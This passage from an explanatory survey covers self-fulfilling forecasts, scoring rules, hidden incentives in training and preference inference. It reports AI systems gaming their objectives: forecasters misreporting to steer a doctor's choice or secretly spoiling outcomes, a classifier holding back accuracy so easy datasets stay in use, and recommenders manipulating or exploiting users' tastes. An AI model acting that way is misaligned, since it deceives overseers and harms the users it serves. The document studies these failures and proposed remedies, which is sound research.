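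Researchers who want accurate models object to stability for a different reason. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that *performative risk* can be very high at a stable point, and therefore proposes that a learner anticipate its own effects and minimise that risk directly. This may be sensible for a shop forecasting its sales, but for a system that predicts what people want, it amounts to adding an incentive to change them.

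### Scoring rules when the forecast has effects

Oesterheld and colleagues found that every strictly proper scoring rule fails to restore honesty in some situations, including ones where the forecaster's influence is mild and only one accurate forecast exists. They also showed that if *f* is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

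The size of the inaccuracy depends on the forecaster's influence. For squared error and two outcomes, it is at most

influence × distance of the forecast from 50%

Influence here means the largest change in the real probability per unit of change in the forecast. In the coin example this gives 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067, which equals the gap between the optimal forecast of 83.3% and the real probability of 76.7%. A forecaster with almost no influence will therefore report almost the real probability.

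To see how large the errors might be with more outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random situations with five outcomes each, 948 of which produced results in time. They measured the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the real ones. The distance averaged 0.10, which is about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. It was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. These situations were artificial, and the announcements could strongly affect the outcomes, so the figures probably overstate the problem for a forecaster with ordinary influence.

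For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as a designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. These rules make the stakes grow exponentially with the probability. A human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. An AI model trained on such a rule might predict badly wherever the stakes are low. The researchers proved that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect.

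Such a rule also doesn't solve the original bank-run problem. It makes the forecaster accurate, but when several forecasts would be accurate, it still favours either the highest or the lowest. A designer could make it favour 5% over 99%, but would have to decide that a run is bad and build that judgement into the score. Scoring forecasts on accuracy was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

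With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The smallest error a designer can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's influence. Questions about what people will do usually have more than two answers, so this result matters more for an assistant than the result for two outcomes.

The remaining option is to change how the forecaster uses its score. In retraining, each new forecast is the best response to the outcomes the previous one produced, and the procedure never compares fixed points with each other. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind, including a prediction market in which each trader has little weight, lead to forecasts at or near fixed points. Which fixed point they reach depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting forecast.

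### One expert, several possible actions

A forecast usually affects the outcome because somebody acts on it. A doctor could therefore ask an expert to forecast the outcome of each treatment she might choose. If the expert's answers affect the patient only through the doctor's choice of treatment, the expert can't make a forecast more accurate by changing how that treatment turns out.

The expert can still influence the choice. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. The doctor will give whichever treatment looks better, and the expert's score is the log loss of its forecast for that treatment. If the expert is honest, the doctor chooses A, and the expected loss is 0.693. If the expert says that A cures only 20% but forecasts B honestly, the doctor chooses B, and the expected loss is 0.562. The expert gets a better score by lying because B's outcome is easier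 to predict, and the false forecast for A is never tested because nobody receives A.

Hudson takes this example from Othman and Sandholm. In 2010 they proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can get a single expert to reveal the best action to someone who always takes the action that looks best. A rule that treated cure and failure differently might succeed, but its designer would have to know which outcomes people prefer.

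Hudson discusses two earlier ways to avoid this result. The doctor could choose at random, giving every treatment some chance, so that any lie might be discovered, but she would then sometimes have to give treatments she knew were terrible. Or she could let the expert choose and reward it based on how well things turn out for her. This again requires her to write down what she values, and it can fail if the outcome changes her values or her ability to report them.

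### Making experts compete

Hudson's own remedy is to ask at least two experts and score each one against the others. Expert *i* receives

score of *i* = accuracy of *i* − average accuracy of the other experts

The experts' scores add up to zero, and a predictable treatment is equally predictable to all of them, so no expert gains from steering the doctor towards one. The doctor considers only the most favourable forecast for each treatment and gives the treatment that looks best. The table shows what happens if the second expert is honest.

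| First expert's report | Treatment given | First expert's loss | Second expert's loss | First expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| "A cures 20%" | A | 0.916 | 0.693 | −0.223 |
| "B cures 60%" | B | 0.815 | 0.562 | −0.253 |

If both experts claimed that A cures 20%, the doctor would give B and both would score zero. This joint lie is unstable, because either expert could then tell the truth about A, which would lead the doctor to choose A and give that expert a score of 0.223. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports that no expert can gain by changing alone) the decision-maker takes the best action and hears the truth about it. He also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only rules of this zero-sum form can achieve this, so honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

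The proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities. Experts have no positive reason to be honest about actions that nobody takes, though a rival could exploit very large lies about those actions. Under a different decision rule, the decision-maker seeks out actions the experts disagree about, which makes honesty about every action strictly best. But the slightest error by one expert would then lead the decision-maker to choose almost at random.

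The list of actions also has to be detailed, because a forecast can still affect the outcome through any choice the list leaves open. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant she would enjoy most but doesn't say what she will order. By predicting that she won't enjoy her meal, the expert might persuade her to order something cheap. Longer lists need not make the method impractical, because the decision-maker can repeatedly compare one half of the list with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

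Hudson tested the idea with neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated user chose actions based on the predictions, and training took account of how each prediction affected the choice. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions the user took but, after an early improvement, much less accurate about actions in general, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both accuracy and the user's results continued to rise. Competition also removed manipulative behaviour from models that had already learned it. The method also worked when the two competitors were copies of the same model with small random differences, which meant they didn't always agree.

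All of this assumes that the experts affect the outcome only through the decision-maker's choice. Suppose both experts say that A cures 50% of patients, but the first can secretly spoil the medicine. If the doctor would still give A on the rival's advice, the first expert could change its forecast to 1%, make sure the treatment fails, and score about 0.68 more than its rival. A lone expert has an incentive to make outcomes predictable, but a competing expert with secret influence has an incentive to make them predictable only to itself. Traders in a prediction market can have the same incentive. The proof also takes the decision-maker's preferences as given, so it does not cover an expert whose forecasts change them.

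### Whether a trained predictor would exploit its influence

These results concern which forecast scores best, not whether training would produce a system that looks for it. *Predictors as Agents*, a forum post, originally argued that it would. Its example is a powerful model that predicts what a camera in an AI laboratory will record. Bob, who suspects that his colleague Alice is plotting against him, consults the model. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does denounce him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. The post argued that a sufficiently powerful model would find both self-fulfilling predictions and output the one whose outcome was easier to predict.

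The author later added a note saying that the argument is wrong. Suppose the model predicts a denunciation 70% of the time and support 30% of the time, and each prediction comes true. The record then contains 70% denunciations, and training on it teaches the model to keep predicting 70%, even if support is much easier to predict. Training moves the model towards what it has observed and does not compare the total error in a world of denunciations with that in a world of support. The author still expects simpler self-fulfilling predictions to be somewhat more common, because of the way models learn.

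Unlike ordinary predictive training, reinforcement learning would make any behaviour that raises the score more likely, including behaviour that changes the world. Ordinary predictive training doesn't even guarantee a self-fulfilling prediction. If a forecast that a style of coat will be fashionable makes people avoid it, a forecaster who keeps learning from the latest season may keep reversing the forecast.

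Another argument is that a text predictor that learns about its own situation could choose answers that make later text easier to predict. Suppose researchers ask a predictor for a promising solar-cell material and then train it on papers about whichever material it names. If papers about pyrite are confusing, naming another material would lead to easier text later. Standard training has no direct way to reward this, because it compares the model's prediction of the word "pyrite" with the current text and doesn't credit the model for the easier papers that follow.

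The proponent of the argument replies that a good predictor has to think ahead. Someone watching television who realises that an advertising break is starting can use this to predict both the next frame and the next few minutes. A predictor might similarly realise that answering "pyrite" will lead to confusing papers. It ought to conclude that confusing papers are more likely than it thought, but if it reasons badly, it might conclude instead that "pyrite" is less likely to be the answer. Its answers would then depend on their consequences, although nobody had trained it to consider them. This could happen, since people make similar mistakes. But an occasional mistake is very different from a consistent policy of making the world predictable, and the proponent doesn't identify anything in training that would turn one into the other.

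Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke raised the issue in 2017 for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle's prediction can confirm itself only if somebody sees it before the outcome that determines its score. If only an automatic scorer receives the answer during training, the oracle can't improve its training score by influencing anyone. This doesn't show how it will behave later, when people read its answers.

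Hudson lists four ways a predictor might exploit its influence anyway. It might search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, either because engineers designed it to or because it learned to. Some process other than gradient descent (the usual step-by-step correction of a model) might select predictors by their results, as competition between companies does. A model trained only on past data might behave differently once it inferred that it could affect the outcome. Finally, engineers might develop powerful models by a quite different method. The second possibility has the most direct experimental evidence.

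### Hidden incentives in training

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether a learner can respond to it. A system has an incentive to make its users more predictable if doing so would lower its error. But if the training method never connects a prediction with its later effects, the incentive remains hidden and the system should behave as though it were absent. They asked whether a change to the training method alone could reveal it.

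The first test is a prediction problem with two random numbers, both of which average zero. Zero is the best forecast for each within a single round, but forecasting more than 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Forecasting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Forecasting just over 0.5 for one adds about 0.25 to its error but eliminates the other's, so the total falls to about 1.25. Ordinary training doesn't find this strategy because each correction depends only on the error in the current round, which the higher forecast increases.

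The researchers then added population-based training, in which several learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the method replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to forecast above 0.5 gets rounds that are easier to predict, so its error is lower and it is more likely to be copied. In large populations, the learners often came to forecast above 0.5. Learners with ordinary training almost never did, although both groups used the same measure of error.

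The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The designers set the learner to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should defect, but with population-based training it often learned to cooperate.

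Q-learning, a simple method, sometimes failed this test even without a population. In three out of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation. Those rounds had better rewards, so it overestimated the immediate benefit of cooperating. Nothing in its design accounted for later rounds, so a designer cannot assume that a short-sighted objective will produce short-sighted behaviour.

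As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that made the next round easier left the benefit to a competitor. In most cases this reduced the unwanted cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, but with ten learners and very frequent selection it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

Armstrong's *Plausibly, almost every powerful algorithm would be manipulative* describes a similar problem in a thought experiment. Programmers train an image classifier to detect skin cancer, using ten datasets at a time. When its error on a dataset has stayed below 0.1 for a few runs, they replace that dataset with a new one. A second process adjusts the training settings to keep the average error low from day to day. Suppose the error on all ten datasets is 0.11. If the error on one of them then stays below 0.1, the programmers swap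 it for a new dataset on which the error is 0.5, and the average rises to about 0.15. The second process will therefore select settings that stop the classifier from getting below 0.1, which keeps the easier datasets in use. As a result, the programmers never learn how accurate the classifier could be.

In another version, the programmers respond to a sudden doubling of the error on one dataset by training on that dataset alone. Suppose the error is 0.5 on nine datasets and 0.1 on the tenth, for an average of 0.46. If the error on the tenth jumps to 0.2, the classifier is trained only on that dataset for a while, and its average error falls to 0.2. The safety measure therefore gives a classifier that minimises average error an incentive to cause the doubling that the measure was meant to correct.

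Commenters objected that the original title claimed far more than one constructed example could support, and Armstrong softened it. One pointed out that programmers could hide their interventions from the process that adjusts the settings. Another noted that the effect depends on what that process measures, since selecting on the current batch alone is much more short-sighted than selecting on the whole training history. Armstrong agreed that it is much harder to make an algorithm manipulative if it truly treats each episode separately, but he argued that programmers have to check that no outer process is optimising across episodes. Krueger and colleagues' experiments support the need for this check, because in most of their tests the trouble began when they added such a process. The experiments do not show that almost every powerful algorithm has one.

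### Recommender systems

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles people see, can get more clicks by changing users than by learning what they like. He says a system that aims for clicks will tend to make users more predictable, because it is easier to find things that predictable people will click on.

A system that maximises clicks has a different objective from one that minimises its error in predicting them. Suppose one user clicks on 99% of what she sees, a second on 60%, and a third on 1%. The expected squared error is 0.0099 for the first and third users and 0.24 for the second. An error-minimising system scores equally well with the first and third users. A click-maximising system scores better with the second user than with the third, although the second is much harder to predict. Predictability helps such a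 system only when it leads to more clicks. Evidence about ordinary recommender systems therefore supports the concern about error-minimising agents only indirectly.

Krueger and colleagues built a toy news recommender whose objective is to predict accurately what users will click. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic. It also makes them more or less likely to return, depending on how much the topic already interested them. The system can therefore do better on its objective by improving its predictions, narrowing users' interests, or driving away those who are hard to predict.

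The researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training in 20 trials, using 20 learners in each population. The population-trained recommenders became accurate sooner, their users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Some of this change would have happened under any recommender, because the researchers had designed the users to change. It is therefore better to compare systems with the same accuracy. In that comparison, population-based training caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Moving the learners between environments, which had worked in the simpler tests, did not help here.

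In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) simulated the more usual kind of recommender, which maximises engagement. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected the system to satisfy. Users with tastes in certain directions made less random choices, which made them easier to engage. The simulation included a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement at each step, and a long-term one, which used reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement.

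The researchers also judged the chosen items by the tastes users had at the start and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations served as a rough substitute for life without a recommender. In a third version, the researchers trained the long-term recommender to do well by all three measures. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users.

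| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone's tastes to the same place. Judged by their original tastes, what these users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system moved people in the same direction, but not as far. Training on all three measures largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that earns its money from engagement might not accept it.

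In practice, nobody can observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 10,000 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. Training the recommender against this model worked nearly as well. However, the model has to assume how tastes lead to choices, as does any method that infers what people want from what they do.

These experiments show that a recommender can learn to change people when doing so helps it meet its objective, but not how often that is the case outside a simulation. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would help the recommender, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The amount also depends on a system's power over its users. The 2023 survey discusses this as performative power, roughly the extent to which a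 firm can change people by changing its algorithm, and suggests that the concept could be useful in competition cases.

Penalising changes in taste also penalises changes that people welcome. If a woman discovers opera through a recommendation and is glad of it, she has moved away from both of the standards that Carroll and colleagues use, and the penalty would count this against the system just as it would an induced obsession. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and a system with an incentive to preserve their preferences would have a reason to withhold both.

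## Why accurate prediction of behaviour does not reveal values

An assistant that could not influence anyone could not make people more predictable, so it could lower its error only by learning more about how they behave. Even if it could predict what a woman would do or say in any situation, it might still not know what she wants.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain someone's observed behaviour. A system that only copies a driver cannot drive better than she does, and it has nothing to copy on a kind of road she has never used. With a reward function that captures her goal of arriving quickly without hitting anyone, it can plan its own driving.

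Early methods assumed that people act almost perfectly. Many later ones assume instead that people are noisily rational, so that they choose better options more often but not always. For a choice between taking something and leaving it, the usual formula is

P(take) = exp(*bR*) / (1 + exp(*bR*))

*R* is how much better taking it is than leaving it, and *b* is how reliably the person picks the better option. She is equally likely to pick either option if *b* is zero, and almost always picks the one that is better for her if *b* is large.

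Suppose a customer at a café takes cake on 80% of her visits. The formula then requires exp(*bR*) to be 4, so *bR* = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Her behaviour determines this product, but not *b* or *R* individually.

| *b* | *R* | Expected log loss (nats) | Explanation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 0.500 | She likes cake and sometimes forgets to order it | Order it for her |
| −1 | −1.386 | 0.500 | Cake is bad for her and she usually gives in | Help her to avoid it |
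| 100 | 0.0139 | 0.500 | She chooses very carefully and barely prefers cake | Don't go to any trouble |

If the first explanation is right, an assistant that ordered cake on every visit would raise her average reward by 0.28 a visit, and one that kept cake away from her would lower it by 1.11. If the second is right, ordering cake would lower her average reward by 0.28 a visit, and keeping it away would raise it by 1.11.

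The third explanation differs from the first only in scale. If every reward in her life were a hundred times smaller and *b* a hundred times larger, her preferences would be the same. The scale matters when the assistant already knows the value of something else in the same units. Suppose fetching the cake means a walk in the rain, which has a reward of −0.5 for her. The walk is worthwhile if *R* is 1.386 but not if it is 0.0139.

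Watching her make more choices does not determine the sign of *b*. Suppose she still takes the cake 60% of the time when she has to walk through the rain for it. With *b* = 1, the cake is worth 1.386 and the walk is worth −0.981. With *b* = −1, she dislikes cake, enjoys walking in the rain, and tends to choose whatever she likes less. Both explanations fit both sets of choices equally well, although the second sounds absurd.

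### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner is the rule that turns what the person wants into what they do, including any mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, π = *p*(*R*), which lists what the person does in every situation.

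The observer in their proof knows the person's whole policy and how the environment responds to each action, so it already predicts the person perfectly. For simplicity, the person always does the same thing in the same situation, though the set-up can also imitate random choices. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. A man who watches videos until two in the morning could therefore want anything, if the observer can assume he is as bad as necessary at getting what he wants.

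Acting on the wrong reward can be costly. Regret is the true value lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for any policy π that an assistant might follow:

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*)

An assistant with no information about the reward therefore cannot rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst that any policy could incur. This is the worst case, and an assistant would usually do better.

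Even if the observer knows how the agent plans, its behaviour leaves some ambiguity about its rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. One can be constructed by choosing any number *h*(*s*) for each situation *s*, then adding the (discounted) expected *h* of the next situation to the reward and subtracting the *h* of the current one. If *h* is 5 at the gym and 0 at home, and there is no discounting, going to the gym earns an extra 5 and coming home loses it. The gain and loss cancel, so the same plan remains best.

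An observer could remove this kind of ambiguity by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe is worse because it comes from not knowing how the person makes mistakes, and observing the person in more environments may not remove it.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this rule, known as Occam's razor, would select the right planner and reward. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

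They found three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be. Here they are for the man who watches videos until two:

| Planner | Reward | What he wants | An assistant maximising this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing | Has no reason to do anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what he does | Keeps him up until two |
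| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | To do anything but what he does | Stops him doing what he usually does |

Each of the three absurd explanations is a program for his policy with a few extra symbols. Any correct explanation also has to produce his policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three explanations are therefore close to the minimum length.

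This depends on the programming language being "reasonable", which here means that simple operations such as finding the largest number or reversing a sign take little code. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the right explanation, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable" that excludes such languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right explanation is considerably more complex than these three, because of how much detail it would need. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of the planner would have to give the size of each such bias. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Philosophers and economists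 have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

These arguments show that the right explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If the brain contains something like goals and a planner, describing them might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The same reasoning also seems to apply to physics, where a list of everything that ever happens is a degenerate alternative to a set of laws. One difference is that a physicist who could predict every experiment, including ones nobody performs, would have most of what she wanted, whereas an assistant that could predict every human action would still have to decide which of those actions were mistakes.

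Another of their results does not rely on the conjecture. If a planner and reward fit the policy, so do the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Describing this second pair takes only two more minus signs. Suppose the right explanation is two bits shorter than its opposite, and the observer halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. The right explanation then gets 80% and its opposite 20%, so an assistant acting on the probability-weighted average of the two rewards would still pursue the right one. But the two-bit advantage could depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding the largest number or the smallest, which has nothing to do with what the man wants.

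### Looking inside the person

Armstrong goes further in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, arguing that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent because this helps us predict it. Armstrong describes a stance we take to find out what would satisfy someone. People easily agree on one another's preferences because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy. An AI without this machinery could predict everyone perfectly and conclude that all human behaviour is fully rational, and Armstrong thinks it would not be wrong.

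The theorem covers only behaviour, and two people who behave identically can still differ internally, so it does not require this conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a full house and can lose only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting very confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

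If Alice were a computer program, someone could tell the two versions of her apart by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below half. However, the person reading the code would have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. Worley's proposal to read values from the brain would also need such labels. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would help too, but only if the observer already assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

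### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which an algorithm has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The algorithm has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano regards even this problem as wide open. Asking the person what she wants would add no information, because the table already contains her answers, and the algorithm would have to interpret them like the rest of her behaviour.

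Christiano's main argument is that accuracy alone cannot make a system do better than people. Engineers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would just do what she does. To improve on her choices, the system has to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes and change those. The model of her mistakes therefore determines which values the system will act on.

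A chess player who leaves her queen undefended has probably made a mistake, because the rules define winning and she is presumably trying to win. It is much harder to say whether someone who leaves a well-paid job to look after a parent has made a mistake. An accurate model of how people change jobs would predict the resignation without showing whether it was a mistake.

Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. A principled answer to what the brain optimises might well be "reproductive success", which is not what people mean by their values. He thinks describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing all their behaviour.

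More data does not correct a wrong model of mistakes. Suppose a man is trying to give up smoking but smokes on nine days out of ten. A system that assumes noisy rationality with *b* = 1 will estimate the value of smoking to him as ln 9, or 2.20. The standard error of the estimate is 0.33 after 100 days and 0.03 after 10,000 days. The extra data strengthens the system's conclusion that he wants to smoke, and its forecasts of his behaviour are well calibrated throughout.

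*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an action's value can change with what the observer assumes about planning or a partner's behaviour, even if preferences stay the same. Suppose a player gives her partner a point in the first round of a game and gets three back in the second. An observer who assumes she planned for this can explain the gift by self-interest, while one who assumes she considers only the current round will conclude that she is generous.

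### People who are still learning

People's choices are also poor evidence of their values when they have not yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she prefers thrillers. A recommender that treated her early choices as settled preferences would be wrong about what she likes. The paper studies what a predictor can learn from seeing each of her choices but not how much she enjoyed the results.

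In the first case, the film-goer is a no-regret learner, which means that her average regret per choice falls towards zero. The predictor can then find her favourite by assuming that it is whatever she chose last time. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the predictor's total regret under this rule is at most 1 more than her own. In a problem with several situations, the predictor applies the rule separately in each.

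A predictor can get every one of a person's choices right and still, in general, be unable to determine her values. Suppose a cinema shows four genres and she always watches thrillers. She might value thrillers at 1 and the rest at 0, or she might value all four at 0.25 and have no reason to switch. Both sets of values fit her choices, and the straight-line distance between them is 0.87, so any estimate the predictor makes must be at least 0.43 away from one of them, however many choices it observes. If the cinema runs out of thrillers, the predictor has no basis for choosing between suggesting a comedy and suggesting an evening at home.

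In the second case, the film-goer is noisily rational and her own estimates become accurate over time. She chooses each genre with a probability proportional to exp(*b* × its estimated value). The predictor can now work backwards from how often she chooses each one:

value of a genre = (ln of its share − average ln of all the shares) / *b*

The formula sets the average value to zero, because adding the same amount to every value would not change her choices. If she watches thrillers 50% of the time, comedies 25%, and dramas and horror films 12.5% each, and *b* is 1, thrillers are worth 0.87, comedies 0.17, and the other two −0.52 each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error per choice falls towards zero, provided she learns quickly enough and tries every genre. The guarantee is weaker if she rarely chooses some genres.

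A person who keeps making mistakes in a known pattern reveals her whole ranking, but she may reveal only her favourite if she soon stops making them. The predictor has to know the pattern in advance, so the method assumes that *b* is known and never negative. If *b* were 2 instead of 1, the same choices would imply values half as large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their noisily rational learner is not a realistic model of human limitations, since she eventually has to estimate every value perfectly. They conjecture, but have not proved, that some method would also bring the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the choice probabilities implied by the predicted values and those implied by the true values towards zero.

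### Mistaking means for ends

A system can also learn the wrong reward from people who know exactly what they want and plan well. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, an assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Eating vegetables is a terminal goal (one she holds for its own sake) in the first case and an instrumental goal in the second.

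A common way to learn a reward is to show people pairs of short sequences of events, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function that predicts their answers. The method assumes that people judge each sequence only by the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues make the more plausible assumption that people also consider what is likely to follow. They prove that the learned reward then equals the long-run value of each situation plus a constant, provided that people compare single steps from the same starting point, the comparisons link all the situations, and there is unlimited data. In that case, the method treats a measure of how promising a situation is as a measure of how good it is to be there.

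A mathematical example has three situations, which could represent a family's holidays. The family waits at home an average of 50 days for a cheap ticket, with a reward of 0 a day. They then spend a day on a crowded train, with a reward of −1, and a day at the sea, with a reward of 20, before returning home. The cycle takes 52 days on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.37 a day.

| | Home | Train | Sea |
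|---|---|---|---|
| True reward per day | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Learned reward per day | 0 | 18.3 | 19.6 |

The learned reward predicts the family's comparisons perfectly, but it is high for the train because the train leads to the sea. An assistant that maximises the learned reward would keep the family on the train permanently, earning 18.3 a day by its own measure, compared with 0.73 a day from completed trips. The family would get −1 a day, the worst possible average.

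A much smaller error can have the same effect. If the learned reward were correct except that a day on the train scored 1 instead of −1, staying on the train would earn 1 a day, while completing trips would earn about 0.40. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value leads to the worst outcome if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. With longer sequences, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value, which causes the same problem.

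The failure occurs only if the best situation is hard to return to and the agent can remain in an unrewarding situation on the way to it. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their formal definition of confusion to be too strict for real systems. They do cite a real case from a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

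They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, then for longer. If the system learned to value the one-minute successes for themselves, it could keep producing them and never cure him, since a cured patient would stop coming. A developer who noticed this would presumably fix it, but the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

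### The danger of knowing someone's weaknesses

Since the right reward depends on the planner, one approach is to learn people's biases first and then infer their values from their behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this is the wrong order, because a system with its own aims that knows only people's irrationalities can get their cooperation by exploiting them. If it knew only their values, it would have to offer them something they value in return.

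Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that chooses one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch all of it. Each video has five features related to preferences, such as its genre, and five related to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

exp(−*d*² − *e*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *e* is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100*d*² to the user, and doing something else is worth 0. Both distances affect whether she watches, but only *d* affects whether she benefits.

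A recommender with full information about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them with an average reward of about −2.4. One that always chose the video closest to users' preferences got them to finish only about 46%, but their average reward was about +3. Two others started with partial information and at first got users to finish fewer videos than the fully informed recommender. The one that started with only users' preferences did less harm at first, and became more harmful as it learned what else kept people watching. The one that started with only users' irrationalities at first exploited them, and became less harmful as it learned preferences. Eventually both behaved like the fully informed recommender.

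Gorman and Armstrong built much of their conclusion into the simulation by deciding that satisfying preferences benefits users and exploiting weaknesses does not. Their results also suggest that withholding information about users' irrationalities merely delays the harm if the system has the wrong objective and can learn from behaviour. Their recommendation to learn values directly is hard to carry out, since behaviour alone does not separate values from irrationalities.

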